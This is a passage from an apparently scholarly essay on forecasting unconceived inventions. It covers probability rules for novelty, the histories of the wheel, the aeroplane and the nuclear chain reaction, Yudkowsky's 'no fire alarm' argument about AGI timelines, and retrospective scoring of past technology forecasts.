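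To see why this is reasonable, suppose she shuffles the 100 files and looks at the last one. The chance that it is unlike all the others is 12 in 100, because 12 files are each the only one of their kind. If inventions arrive in no particular order, the 100th invention also had a 12 in 100 chance of being unlike the others, and the 101st should have about the same chance of being new.

*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2024) discusses a more flexible rule that statisticians developed in the 1990s. If the examiner has seen N inventions of K different kinds, the chance that the next one is a new kind is (αK + θ)/(N + θ). Here θ reflects how strongly she expected novelty at the start, and α sets how much each new kind raises her expectation of more. With θ = 1 and α = 0, she gets De Morgan's 1%. With θ = 1 and α = 0.4, she gets 13/101, or about 13%,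 from the same 100 inventions. Someone who had to choose α before seeing any inventions would have little evidence to base the choice on.

The examiner can also estimate the chance that a new kind of invention will arrive within a given period. If five inventions arrive each year and each has a 12% chance of being a new kind, the chance that none is a new kind is 0.88⁵, or about 53%, so the chance of at least one within a year is about 47%. This calculation keeps the 12% fixed, although the estimate would change slightly with each arrival. For example, if the next invention is a new kind, 13 of 101 inventions will be the only one of their kind, and the estimate will rise to 12.9%.

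She has now put a probability on an unconceived possibility without describing it. Schipper recommends this approach for a funding agency that wants to know how likely its next project is to produce something new. He agrees that nobody can assign probabilities to particular ideas that nobody has had, but the agency can still ask whether the next result will be new or repeat an earlier one.

She can't tell from the 47% what the new kind will be or whether it will matter, since the wheel and a bottle opener would each count as one new kind. The figure also depends on how she sorts the files. If she uses broad categories such as "transport" and "medicine", every category may contain at least two inventions, which would make the estimate 0%. If she treats every invention as a separate kind, the estimate will be 100%.

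Her past cases may also be a poor guide to future ones. Her files leave out unpatented inventions, which may include more of the strange ones. The order in which inventions arrive also tends to matter, because some make others possible. Nobody could have invented the spam filter before e-mail. Schipper writes that the order can be ignored if the process works in a similar way each time, as when an agency chooses every project by the same procedure. This assumption is more plausible for five years of one agency's grants than for five thousand years of invention.

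### Revising beliefs after a new idea

Once somebody describes a new possibility, the forecaster has to fit it in with the beliefs she already holds. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that she keep the ratios between her old probabilities. Suppose she had assumed that the first cold cure would be either a pill or a spray, and a colleague then suggests a skin patch:

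| First cold cure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pill | 60% | 48% |
| Nasal spray | 40% | 32% |
| Skin patch | not on the list | 20% |

She still thinks a pill is one and a half times as likely as a spray. The name comes from a comparison with ordinary updating. A Bayesian who learns that one possibility is false removes it and divides its probability among the others in proportion to their own probabilities. Here the forecaster adds a possibility and takes its probability from the others in the same proportions.

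The rule doesn't tell her to give the patch 20%. She could have chosen 2% or 80% and kept the same ratio between pill and spray. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) adds a condition called wariness, which applies when a contract designer learns that the other party might be of a type she hadn't considered. The designer has to give at least some of the new types some probability. The paper also notes that the other party may have strategic reasons for bringing up a possibility. If the colleague who suggests the patch works for a company that makes patches, the forecaster may want to take that into account.

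Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism fails as a general rule, because a new idea can be evidence about old ones. Before Einstein, physicists had views on whether the measured speed of light would depend on the observer's speed, but they had never considered special relativity. Learning of the theory and accepting it changed the relative probabilities they gave the two answers, and it would have been absurd for them to keep the old ratio.

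The philosopher Anna Mahtani has a simpler example, which Steele and Stefánsson discuss. Someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You therefore give 50% to heads and 50% to a lion. Then you learn that some coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead. If you give Stonehenge 10% and keep the ratio between heads and the lion the same, each gets 45%. But the coin is still fair, so heads should stay at 50% and the lion should fall to 40%.

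A defender of the rule can split the change into two steps. You first add the new possibility and keep the old ratios, and then you adjust the ratios because you have learned something. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as an artificial way to save the rule, since nothing happens between the steps that you could learn from. The criticism seems right for the coin, where hearing about Stonehenge is enough to show that 45% for heads is wrong.

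They do think the ratio between two old possibilities can stay the same when the new one has no bearing on which of them is more likely. They admit this is close to true by definition. Karni later worked with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) on a more general version, in which a discovery can also rule out something a person had thought possible.

Breakthroughs are probably hard cases for the rule because they tend to help some inventions more than others. Suppose the bicycle manufacturer thinks her best-selling model in ten years is equally likely to be a folding bicycle or an electric one. An engineer then describes a kind of battery that nobody had thought of, which would weigh a tenth as much as the usual ones. Even if she isn't sure the battery will work, she should now think the electric bicycle more likely than the folding one.

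### Planning for ideas that have not arrived

People can also expect to have new ideas without knowing what those ideas will be. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes a decision maker who tries out actions to learn what causes what. In the basic model, she is always certain that the truth is among the theories she is considering, even if she has repeatedly had to abandon earlier sets of theories. The paper then considers someone who knows she may be missing some theories but can't say which. Her view seems more sensible. Simon Grant and John Quiggin argue that people who have often discovered possibilities they had missed should infer that there are probably more.

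Steele and Stefánsson defend a rule for someone in this position. If she can say what credences she might hold after her ideas have changed, and she expects to judge well then, her credence now should be the average of those later credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose the cold-cure forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that somebody will think of a promising new approach within five years. If somebody does, she expects to put the chance that a cure will be on sale by 2040 at 30%. If nobody does, she expects to put it at 5%. Her credence now should be 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%.

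She can do this without knowing what the new approach is, but she needs some basis for the 40% and the 30%, such as how often researchers on similar diseases have found new approaches and how often those approaches led to cures. The rule only keeps her present forecast consistent with the ones she expects to make later.

A possibility can affect a decision even if nobody can describe it. Steele and Stefánsson consider a policy-maker who could cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. She might favour this in every scenario she can list and still refuse because of what she may have missed. For instance, she might assign a 90% probability to her listed scenarios, with an average gain of £10 billion, and 10% to something else, with an average loss of £200 billion. Her expected loss would be £11 billion.

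An observer who knew how she valued the listed scenarios could infer from her refusal that the unlisted ones worried her. Karni and Vierø (2016) set out conditions under which people's choices reveal how likely they think they are to discover consequences they can't now imagine. This defines that credence in terms of behaviour, as Ramsey and de Finetti did for ordinary credences. But the definition applies only to people whose choices are consistent enough to meet the conditions. Kay doubts that people choose as if they had probabilities even for outcomes they can describe.

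### Possibilities that nobody can list

In *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), the biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that biologists can't list in advance everything that could evolve, because each new adaptation changes what can evolve next. Physicists, by contrast, can state all the possible positions and speeds of the balls on a billiard table before anyone plays a shot. Kauffman calls the steps open to evolution at a given moment the "adjacent possible". He repeats the claim in *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition in the Evolving Universe?* (2024), which describes evolution as a construction that nobody could deduce beforehand.

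The argument in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012) depends on the claim that the possible uses of an organism's parts are indefinite in number and have no natural order, so no algorithm can list them. Similarly, people use a screwdriver to drive screws, but also to open paint tins, prop up windows and scrape mud off boots, and it is hard to see how anyone could list every other use.

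These papers are about living things, but the analogy to inventions is natural. The wheel made watermills and clocks possible, and nobody could have listed them before there were wheels. If Kauffman is right, forecasters will always need a catch-all category, however long they work on their lists.

Forecasters can still estimate how often something new will turn up, just as the patent office can predict the number of applications without knowing what they will contain. Kauffman's argument is a reason to doubt that the rate will stay steady, because a process that keeps changing what is possible may also change how fast new things appear. But the argument doesn't show that the rate will change, which has to be judged from the observed rates of novelty and discovery.

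The formal work therefore supports Kay and King's point that nobody could have given a probability to the wheel in particular before anyone had the concept, and Schipper says much the same about future technologies. But it counts against them if they meant that people can't talk about probability at all until they have described the outcomes. "The next invention will be of a kind not in my files" is a clear claim, and the examiner can bet on it and find out whether she won.

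The models are much less help against Kay and King's complaint that such numbers mislead people. The examiner's estimates from the same 100 files ranged from 1% to 13%, depending on the rule, and the Good-Turing estimate could have been anywhere from 0% to 100% if she had sorted the files differently. If a Stone Age forecaster knew of five inventions, each the only one of its kind, the Good-Turing estimate would have given him a 100% chance that the next would also be of a new kind.

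Even with a good estimate of this sort, he would not have known when to expect the next invention. The examiner could calculate a probability for the coming year only because she already knew that about five inventions arrive each year. Anyone who wants to date a breakthrough needs a similar rate, which has to come from the history of earlier inventions.

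## What was known and said before the wheel, the aeroplane and the nuclear chain reaction

If describing an invention amounts to making it, as the wheel argument claims, the first good description and the first working device should appear at about the same time. For the aeroplane and the nuclear chain reaction they did not:

| Invention | Early idea | Missing piece | Working device |
|---|---|---|---|
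| Wheeled vehicle | Clay animals, apparently on wheels, at least a century before the first carts | Probably accurate carpentry | About 3500 BC |
| Aeroplane | George Cayley's fixed-wing design, 1799 | A light engine and a way to steer | December 1903 |
| Nuclear chain reaction | Leo Szilard's idea, September 1933 | An element that would sustain it | December 1942 |

Nobody left a written account of the wheel from before its invention, but archaeologists have found some of what its inventors had to work with. For the two modern inventions, letters, speeches and newspapers also show whether the best-informed people expected them.

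### The wheel

The earliest firm evidence of wheeled vehicles comes from places thousands of kilometres apart. *The Neolithic burial sequence at Flintbek LA 3, north Germany* (Mischka, 2011) dates cart tracks beneath a burial mound near the Baltic to between 3420 and 3385 BC. A pot from Bronocice in Poland has a drawing of a wagon, and a cattle bone from the same settlement dates from between 3631 and 3380 BC. The oldest known wooden wheel and axle, from Slovenia, date from roughly 3360 to 3120 BC. Clay tablets from Uruk, in present-day Iraq, have signs for wheeled vehicles. Material from the same layer is about as old as the Polish bone, but the tablets were not in their original place, so their age is less certain.

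In 1951 the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe dated the first wheeled vehicles in Mesopotamia to around 3000 BC and those in central and northern Europe to about two thousand years later. Radiocarbon dating has since removed that gap, and Bondár, in *Prehistoric Innovations*, concludes that people probably invented wheeled vehicles in several places. Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel* argues instead that the invention was so difficult that it probably happened only once and then spread quickly.

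How predictable the wheel was depends partly on whether it was invented more than once. If several peoples invented it independently within a few generations, conditions by then must have favoured it, and someone who knew those conditions might have expected it. If it was invented only once, luck may have played a larger part. Radiocarbon dating can't settle the question, because a vehicle so useful could have spread across Eurasia in less time than the method can resolve.

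The idea of a disc turning with a rod was already very old. *12,000-year-old spindle whorls and the innovation of wheeled rotational technologies* traces it back to the small pierced weights that people put on a stick to keep it spinning while they twisted fibre into thread. According to Burmeister's *Innovation as a Possibility*, potters in Iran and Mesopotamia were using wheels in the fifth millennium BC.

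Some people may have had small wheeled objects before they had carts. The Tripolye people, who lived mainly in what is now Ukraine, made clay animals with holes through the legs, apparently for two axles. In *Children and innovation*, Riede, Walsh and colleagues (2021) date the figures to at least a century before the first carts and wagons. No axles or wheels have survived, so the holes may have had another purpose. The Tripolye people also used cattle to pull sledges, and Riede and colleagues suggest that children who had played with the figures and watched the sledges were well placed to combine the two. This is plausible but hard to test.

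If the figures did have wheels, someone holding a clay bull on wheels could have asked whether anybody would ever put a sledge on wheels too. The wheel was by then more like the black swan than the spam filter, because nobody had to explain a series of other inventions before asking about it.

Building the wheel was harder, largely because it had to fit the axle so exactly. The anthropologist David Anthony told Scientific American that the ends of the axle and the holes in the wheels had to be almost perfectly round and smooth. A thick axle caused too much friction and a thin one broke under the load, so the first wagon makers built narrow wagons, whose short axles could be fairly thin. Anthony thinks carpentry probably delayed the wheel until about 3500 BC, because copper chisels became common in the Near East only after about 4000 BC. He also thinks nobody could have developed the wheel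 and axle in stages, because they were no use until every part worked.

Alacoque, Bulliet and James (2024) disagree on that last point in *Reconstructing the invention of the wheel using computational structural analysis and design*. They propose that copper miners in the Carpathian Mountains of eastern Europe developed the wheel gradually, from about 3900 BC. In their account, the miners began with loose rollers under a box of ore. Once the box had passed over a roller, somebody would have had to lift the roller round to the front in a narrow tunnel, so the miners cut sockets in the bottom of the box to hold the rollers in place.

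The rollers then rubbed against the sockets, and thinning their middles made the box easier to push. The force needed to push such a cart is

P = mgμr / √(1 + μ²(1 − r²)),

where m is the mass of the cart without its wheels, g is the acceleration due to gravity, μ measures the friction between box and roller, and r is the thickness of the middle divided by that of the ends. Take a 100 kg cart with μ = 0.3. If the roller is equally thick all the way along, r is 1 and pushing the cart takes about as much force as lifting 30 kg. If the middle is a tenth as thick as the ends, it takes about as much as lifting 3 kg. By then the roller has become two wheels joined by an axle.

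Alacoque and colleagues had a computer program start with a solid roller and make small changes that reduced the pushing force while keeping the structure stiff. Grooves appeared in the roller and deepened, the middle narrowed, and after 776 rounds the program had produced two wheels on an axle. The wheels and axle turned together, as they do in the Slovenian find. A cart with such wheels is hard to turn, but this would matter less in a straight mine tunnel. Wheels that turn separately from the axle came about 500 years later, according to the study.

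If this is right, the Stone Age conversation MacIntyre imagined may never have taken place. Nobody would have needed the concept of a wheel to make one, because each miner only had to want a cart slightly easier to push than the last. A forecaster in the mine could have predicted that carts would keep getting easier to push without any idea of their eventual shape.

The simulation is weak evidence that this happened, though. Alacoque and colleagues started from the known wheel and looked for conditions under which the program would reach it, so they showed that a gradual path was possible but not that anyone took it. They admit there is no direct evidence of rollers in the region. Their main archaeological evidence is more than 150 clay mugs shaped like four-wheeled wagons, which they link to the Boleráz culture of the Carpathians. However, Mischka lists box-shaped pottery from that culture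 only among hypothetical vehicles.

People in ancient Mexico had wheels but no carts. In 1946 the archaeologist Gordon Ekholm collected the known examples of small wheeled figures from Mexico. He concluded that people there had understood the principle of the wheel before the Spanish conquest, as the opening of his paper shows (transcribed in B. H. Roberts Foundation's *Gordon F. Ekholm discusses the discoveries of wheeled toys in pre-Columbian Mexico*). One such figure is a clay jaguar from Veracruz, on the Gulf coast, which Bowers Museum's *Wheeled Jaguar Effigy, Veracruz, Mexico* dates to about AD 550–800. When the Spanish arrived about seven centuries later, nobody in Mexico was using wheels for transport.

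Cabinet's *Wheeled Animal Effigies in Mesoamerica* (2013) lists rugged country and a lack of draft animals among the proposed reasons why Mesoamerica had no wagons. Burmeister argues that a wagon needs something that rotates, a body to hold the load and an animal to pull it, and that people in Central America lacked only the animal. The lack of animals can't be the whole explanation, because people can push or pull carts themselves, as Burmeister notes they later did in China.

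The Mexican figures are strong evidence that describing a wheel is not the same as inventing wheeled transport. Their makers went beyond description and built small working models, yet carts never followed. Someone in Veracruz in AD 700 who saw a wheeled jaguar would have had good reason to predict carts within a century, but the prediction would have been wrong.

### The aeroplane

George Cayley, a Yorkshire landowner, engraved a design for a flying machine on a silver disc in 1799. Most earlier inventors had tried to copy birds, whose wings both hold them up and push them forward. Cayley separated the two jobs, using fixed wings to hold the machine up and paddles to drive it forward, with a tail to keep it steady. Aeroplanes still work in roughly this way, apart from the paddles.

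In *On Aerial Navigation*, published in 1809 and 1810, Cayley wrote that a flying machine needed only an engine that produced more power for its weight than muscles do. He could describe how to build the wings and tail, but he could describe the engine only by what it had to do. He was sure that people would soon be travelling by air with their families and luggage. He built gliders that could carry a person, but he died in 1857 without seeing a suitable engine.

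By the 1890s, control had replaced engine power as the main obstacle to flight. In 1894 Hiram Maxim, a machine-gun inventor, tested a steam-powered flying machine that weighed more than three tonnes. It produced enough lift to break the rails holding it down, but he had no good way to control it in the air. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal steered his gliders by swinging his body. He made about 2,000 glides before August 1896, when a gust tipped his glider up and he fell to his death.

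In a letter dated 8 December 1896, Lord Kelvin declined an invitation to join the Aeronautical Society and declared that he had no faith in flight except by balloon. Kay and King give the year as 1895. The difference matters a little because in May 1896 Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, had flown an unmanned steam-powered model for about a kilometre. Kelvin was an eminent physicist but did not work on flight, so his letter is better evidence of what distinguished outsiders thought than of what people working on it knew.

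Wilbur Wright was as much of an insider as anyone. In the summer of 1901, he and his brother Orville tested a glider that produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated and sometimes turned the wrong way. In a 1908 speech in Paris, Wilbur recalled telling Orville on the way home that people would not fly for fifty years. In another account, he remembered saying that it would not happen in their lifetimes. He gave both accounts after he had proved himself wrong, so the exact figure is unreliable, but he was clearly discouraged. Octave Chanute, an engineer who had watched the same flights, told the brothers that their results were better than anyone's before them.

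Only weeks later, in a lecture to engineers in Chicago, Wilbur divided the problem into wings, power, and balance and steering. He said that others had already largely solved the first two, and he thought the age of flying machines would arrive once somebody solved the third. He could name the remaining problem but had little idea how long it would take to solve.

It took about a year. That autumn the brothers tested some 200 small wings in a homemade wind tunnel and learned that the published figures they had relied on were wrong. Their 1902 glider had a movable rudder and could turn under control. The main jobs left were to make propellers and find a light engine. The aeroplane was now less like a breakthrough and more like the lighter bicycle, but hardly anyone outside the brothers' circle knew.

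Outsiders were watching Langley, who had army money and an engine that produced about 52 horsepower. The Wrights' engine, which their mechanic Charles Taylor built in six weeks, produced 12. On 7 October 1903 Langley's full-size machine fell into the Potomac River. Two days later the *New York Times* suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might take "from one million to ten million years" to produce a machine that really flew. The Wrights flew on 17 December. Their longest flight that day lasted 59 seconds and covered about 260 metres.

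Some predictions were much closer. In an 1897 magazine article, Langley correctly predicted that the air would soon be open to travel, and he expected others to finish the work. The novelist H. G. Wells wrote in *Anticipations* (1901) that a successful aeroplane would fly and land safely long before 2000 and "very probably before 1950". Wells did not know how to control an aeroplane, but he knew about Langley and Lilienthal, and he allowed a wide margin for the date.

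Langley's optimism is hard to use as a guide, however, because Cayley, also the leading expert of his day, had sounded just as confident in 1809. Readers who trusted Langley would have been right, but those who trusted Cayley would have expected the aeroplane nearly a century too early.

### The nuclear chain reaction

In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron (one of the particles in an atom's nucleus) hits a nucleus and splits it. This releases energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. If each split leads to two more, the eightieth round will have about 10²⁴ splits, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. That is why such a small amount can release so much energy.

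H. G. Wells wrote about atomic energy long before anyone knew of the neutron chain reaction. In his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), a scientist learns in 1933 how to release the energy stored in heavy elements. Atomic engines follow in 1953, and pilots later drop "atomic bombs" on cities. The bombs burn for weeks instead of exploding all at once. Wells had read the chemist Frederick Soddy, who knew from radioactivity that atoms held enormous amounts of energy. The novel describes what atomic power could do, but Wells had to invent how it worked, because James Chadwick did not discover the neutron until 1932.

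On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist in Britain, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". His reasoning was sound for the method physicists then used, which was to fire particles at atoms. An occasional hit released more energy than the particle had carried, but nearly all the particles missed, so the experiment as a whole used far more energy than it produced. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford privately took the possibility of atomic energy more seriously.

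Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in London and was annoyed. He had read Wells's novel the year before. Later that month, as he remembered it, he was crossing a street in Bloomsbury when he realized that an element that absorbed one neutron and gave out two would keep the reaction going without anyone having to keep firing particles at it.

Szilard applied for a patent in March 1934 and added to it that summer. In the application, he described a chain reaction carried by neutrons and explained that a piece of material above a certain size could explode. He did not know which element would work. He first favoured beryllium and later tried indium, but neither worked. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret for him, to suggest withdrawing it.

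That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were finishing a paper on bombarding uranium with neutrons. They had found barium, an element with a little over half the mass of uranium. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split, and Frisch named the process fission. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had almost certainly caused fission in 1934 by firing neutrons at uranium, but they thought they had made new, heavier elements. For more than four years after that, Szilard had looked elsewhere for the reaction he needed. When he heard about fission in January 1939, he asked the Admiralty to ignore his letter.

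Fermi was now in New York, and Szilard wanted him to keep any work on chain reactions secret. According to Szilard, Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!" Fermi thought there was only a remote possibility that fission would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. The physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard later said that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

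In March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn observed that fission did release extra neutrons. Much work remained, including finding graphite pure enough to slow the neutrons without absorbing too many. Fermi, who had earlier put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%, led the work. On 2 December 1942, less than four years after that estimate, his team started the first self-sustaining chain reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite under the stands of a Chicago sports ground.

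Fermi's number is useful here because he gave it before anyone knew whether a chain reaction was possible. It meant something to the people in the room, though Kay and King might call it worthless. Rabi could disagree about how to respond to it, and two months later Szilard and Zinn had evidence that should have raised it.

Szilard, like Cayley, had described most of an invention in detail but one essential part only by its function. In both cases the missing part was clear enough to ask about. From 1809 anyone could ask when there would be a light enough engine, and from 1934 the few people who knew of Szilard's idea could ask whether any element would give out two neutrons for each one it absorbed. A defender of the wheel argument could reply that neither man had described the whole invention, since whoever filled in the last part would have completed it. This is partly true of Szilard's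 missing element, but even after Hahn and Strassmann supplied it, the pile took four more years.

### Fusion power and the Moon landing

People retell the stories of Wilbur Wright and Fermi because their forecasts turned out so badly, so the stories are weak evidence that experts can't see an invention coming even when it is only a few years away. A forecast in 1810 that nobody would fly an aeroplane for ninety years would have been right, but no one would have any reason to quote it now.

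People pick out striking successes in the same way. Wells gets credit for foreseeing the atomic bomb and the aeroplane. But in *Anticipations*, the book with the aeroplane forecast, he also wrote that he could not imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocating its crew and sinking. By 1915, German submarines were sinking large numbers of ships.

Experts expected fusion power much too early. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within twenty years. In January 1958 British scientists announced that a machine called ZETA was producing neutrons. John Cockcroft, who ran the laboratory, said he was 90% certain that they came from fusion in hot gas, the kind of fusion a power station would need. Within months his team found that the neutrons came from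 an instability in the gas.

Cockcroft's 90% and Fermi's 10% were equally bad forecasts, each with a Brier score of 0.81. Fermi's is better known, at least among people who write about surprising technology, and anyone who had heard only that one might think physicists are generally too pessimistic.

In 1980 the US Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration fusion plant by 2000, but it never provided the money the plan required. Supporters of fusion can fairly say that this forecast was conditional on funding, but they can't say the same of Bhabha's, which named no condition. In December 2022 a laser experiment in California produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The lasers had drawn around 300 megajoules from the grid, so this was still a long way from a power station.

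The Moon landing, by contrast, came on time. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back before the end of the decade. Americans then had fifteen minutes' experience of human spaceflight. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, and its crew returned to Earth four days later.

Kennedy had reason to think a Moon landing was possible. A few weeks before the speech, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun had advised the government that a crash programme could land people on the Moon in 1967 or 1968. NASA had not yet chosen a way to get there, and its engineers still had hard problems to solve. The main engine of the Saturn V rocket, for instance, kept destroying itself in tests, and they fixed it largely by trial and error. But they already had rockets, and physicists had understood the Moon's motion for centuries. The landing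 needed a great deal of new engineering but no unknown principle, so it was probably more like making a lighter bicycle than curing the common cold.

The Moon landing forecast was also a target, and people can spend money to meet a target. At its peak, NASA received more than 4% of federal spending. In August 1969 von Braun presented a plan to put people on Mars in 1982. He had the same kind of knowledge as before and had just been proved roughly right about the Moon, but the government did not fund the Mars programme and nobody went.

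These cases are also hand-picked, so they can't establish how often experts are too early or too late. They do show that experts err in both directions, and suggest that it helps to know whether an invention still needs money and engineering or an idea that nobody has had yet.

### The fire-alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could be disastrous, cited Wilbur Wright's estimate that flight was fifty years away and Fermi's estimate of a 10% chance of a chain reaction in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. From cases like Wright's and Fermi's, Yudkowsky inferred that important technologies very often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to some of the scientists who are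 about to build them.

He argued that experts would probably say AGI was far away whether or not it was, so people should prepare without waiting for experts to agree that it is near. He did not infer that AGI was close. He thought nobody could tell how many more ideas it would need or how long it would take to have them.

An expert's "not for decades" is reassuring only to the extent that experts say it more often about distant inventions than about near ones. Suppose they say it about 90% of inventions that are decades away and 50% of those that will arrive within five years. If 10% of the inventions under discussion will arrive within five years and the rest are decades away, then out of every 1,000, experts will say it about 50 near ones and 810 distant ones. Hearing it should therefore reassure someone only slightly, lowering their estimate of the chance that the invention is near from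 10% to about 6%.

The 90% and the 50% are made up, and stories like Wilbur Wright's aren't enough to estimate the real figures, because they all come from inventions that did arrive soon. An estimate of the 50% would also have to include near inventions that experts recognized as near, such as Langley's case or the Moon landing. An estimate of the 90% would have to include distant inventions, such as fusion, where experts said "twenty years" and were wrong. So Yudkowsky's examples show that an invention can be two or three years away while one of its own inventors thinks it unlikely or remote, but not that this happens "very often".

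The rest of Yudkowsky's essay is about how people react to danger. He describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. When people were alone, 75% reported it. When three people sat together, someone reported it in only 38% of the groups. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look foolish by panicking when others seem calm. A fire alarm helps because everybody hears it and knows everybody else has too, so leaving the building stops being embarrassing. He argues that no event will do the same for AGI before it is too late.

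Katja Grace, who founded the forecasting research group AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She doubted that fire alarms work mainly by sparing people embarrassment, and that fear of embarrassment held back the people in the smoky room. They may, for example, have taken the others' calm as evidence that there was no fire. She also argued that people often deal with dangers that have no alarm. As evidence builds up, some people start to take it seriously, which makes it easier for others to do so.

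Her reply does little to rebut Yudkowsky's point about the dates, since an invention can still surprise its inventors even if people can prepare for it without an alarm. But the history of the chain reaction partly supports her. In August 1939, more than three years before the Chicago pile, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped write. It warned that a chain reaction in uranium might soon be possible and could lead to extremely powerful bombs. Roosevelt set up a committee that autumn, and its first grant for the research was $6,000.

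## How dated technology forecasts have scored

Several researchers have taken lists of old forecasts and checked every item they could, rather than hand-picking stories like Wilbur Wright's and Fermi's. They judged 14% of long-range technology forecasts correct in one study and 76% in another.

### Asking a panel for dates

One of the earliest lists of dated forecasts came from RAND, a research institute in California that advised the US Air Force. According to a later RAND review, its staff had been developing a way to question experts, called the Delphi method, since the late 1940s. A coordinator sends every expert the same questionnaire, circulates a summary of the answers with the reasons for the extreme ones, and asks whether anyone wants to revise their answers. The answers are anonymous, so the most senior or eloquent person can't sway the group. Daye (2018), drawing on RAND's archives,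 describes how the inventors kept changing the design for twenty years, so one Delphi study's accuracy may be a poor guide to another's.

Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) used the method to date future developments in fields such as automation, space travel and weapons. Many of the forecasts were ranges of years, each covering the middle half of the experts' answers. For example, the panel expected reliable weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, and a widely accessible central data store between 1971 and 1991.

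More than fifty years later, the foundation Open Philanthropy funded a check of this study and 15 other documents. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, reports that her team could judge whether 61 of the RAND forecasts had come true, and that only about 16% of those had. A forecast that gave a range counted as correct only if the event fell inside it. This was a harsh test, because RAND's ranges showed how much the experts disagreed, not how unsure each of them was. If they all answered 1975, the range would be a single year, even if each expert was unsure by a decade.

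Some of the forecasts were also hard to interpret, and Mullins's team suspected it was misreading them. The panel predicted that soldiers would carry a light rocket weapon by 1984, but American soldiers had carried one, the bazooka, since 1942. It also predicted "general immunizations" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, although doctors had been vaccinating people against particular diseases for decades.

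### Computing and everything else

In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. The top two ratings were for remarkable and good predictions that had come true, and the third was for something that might still happen. About 45 of the hundred forecasts counted as correct, meaning that their average rating was at least as good as the second.

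Muehlhauser (2017), reviewing the exercise for Open Philanthropy, lists cheap high-capacity communication, business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes among the best forecasts. His list of the worst includes human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap defences against ballistic missiles.

About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, had already seen a similar pattern in Kahn and Wiener's work. He wrote that projecting past trends forward from 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because forecasters in 1967 could already see computers getting steadily better and cheaper. Falling costs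 also let more people experiment, which helped sustain the trend.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a smaller gap of the same kind. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a US Army project and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged the forecasts in their own fields. The average score was 0.76 on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

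Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, though they couldn't tell why from their data. The three studies are less independent than they look, because all of them covered decades in which engineers kept making chips smaller and cheaper. That unusually long trend may account for much of the success, which therefore gives little reason to expect similar accuracy in a field with no such trend, such as treatments for the common cold.

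### Right idea, wrong decade

Fye and colleagues compared nine features of each forecast, including its field, its country of origin and how mature the technology was. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was correct if the event came between 1997 and 2003. According to Kott and Perconti, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead met this standard, but only 14% of longer ones did.

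Both studies of large databases came from the Tauri Group, which later became part of Bryce. For the US Defense Department, the firm extracted 2,279 technology forecasts from 300 documents and was able to check 1,055 of them. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) summarizes the results. The events that experts predicted were the most likely to have happened by the time of the check, but forecasts based on numerical trends predicted dates more accurately. This would make sense if experts know which devices are feasible but can't foresee the budgets, suppliers and customers that determine when those devices arrive.

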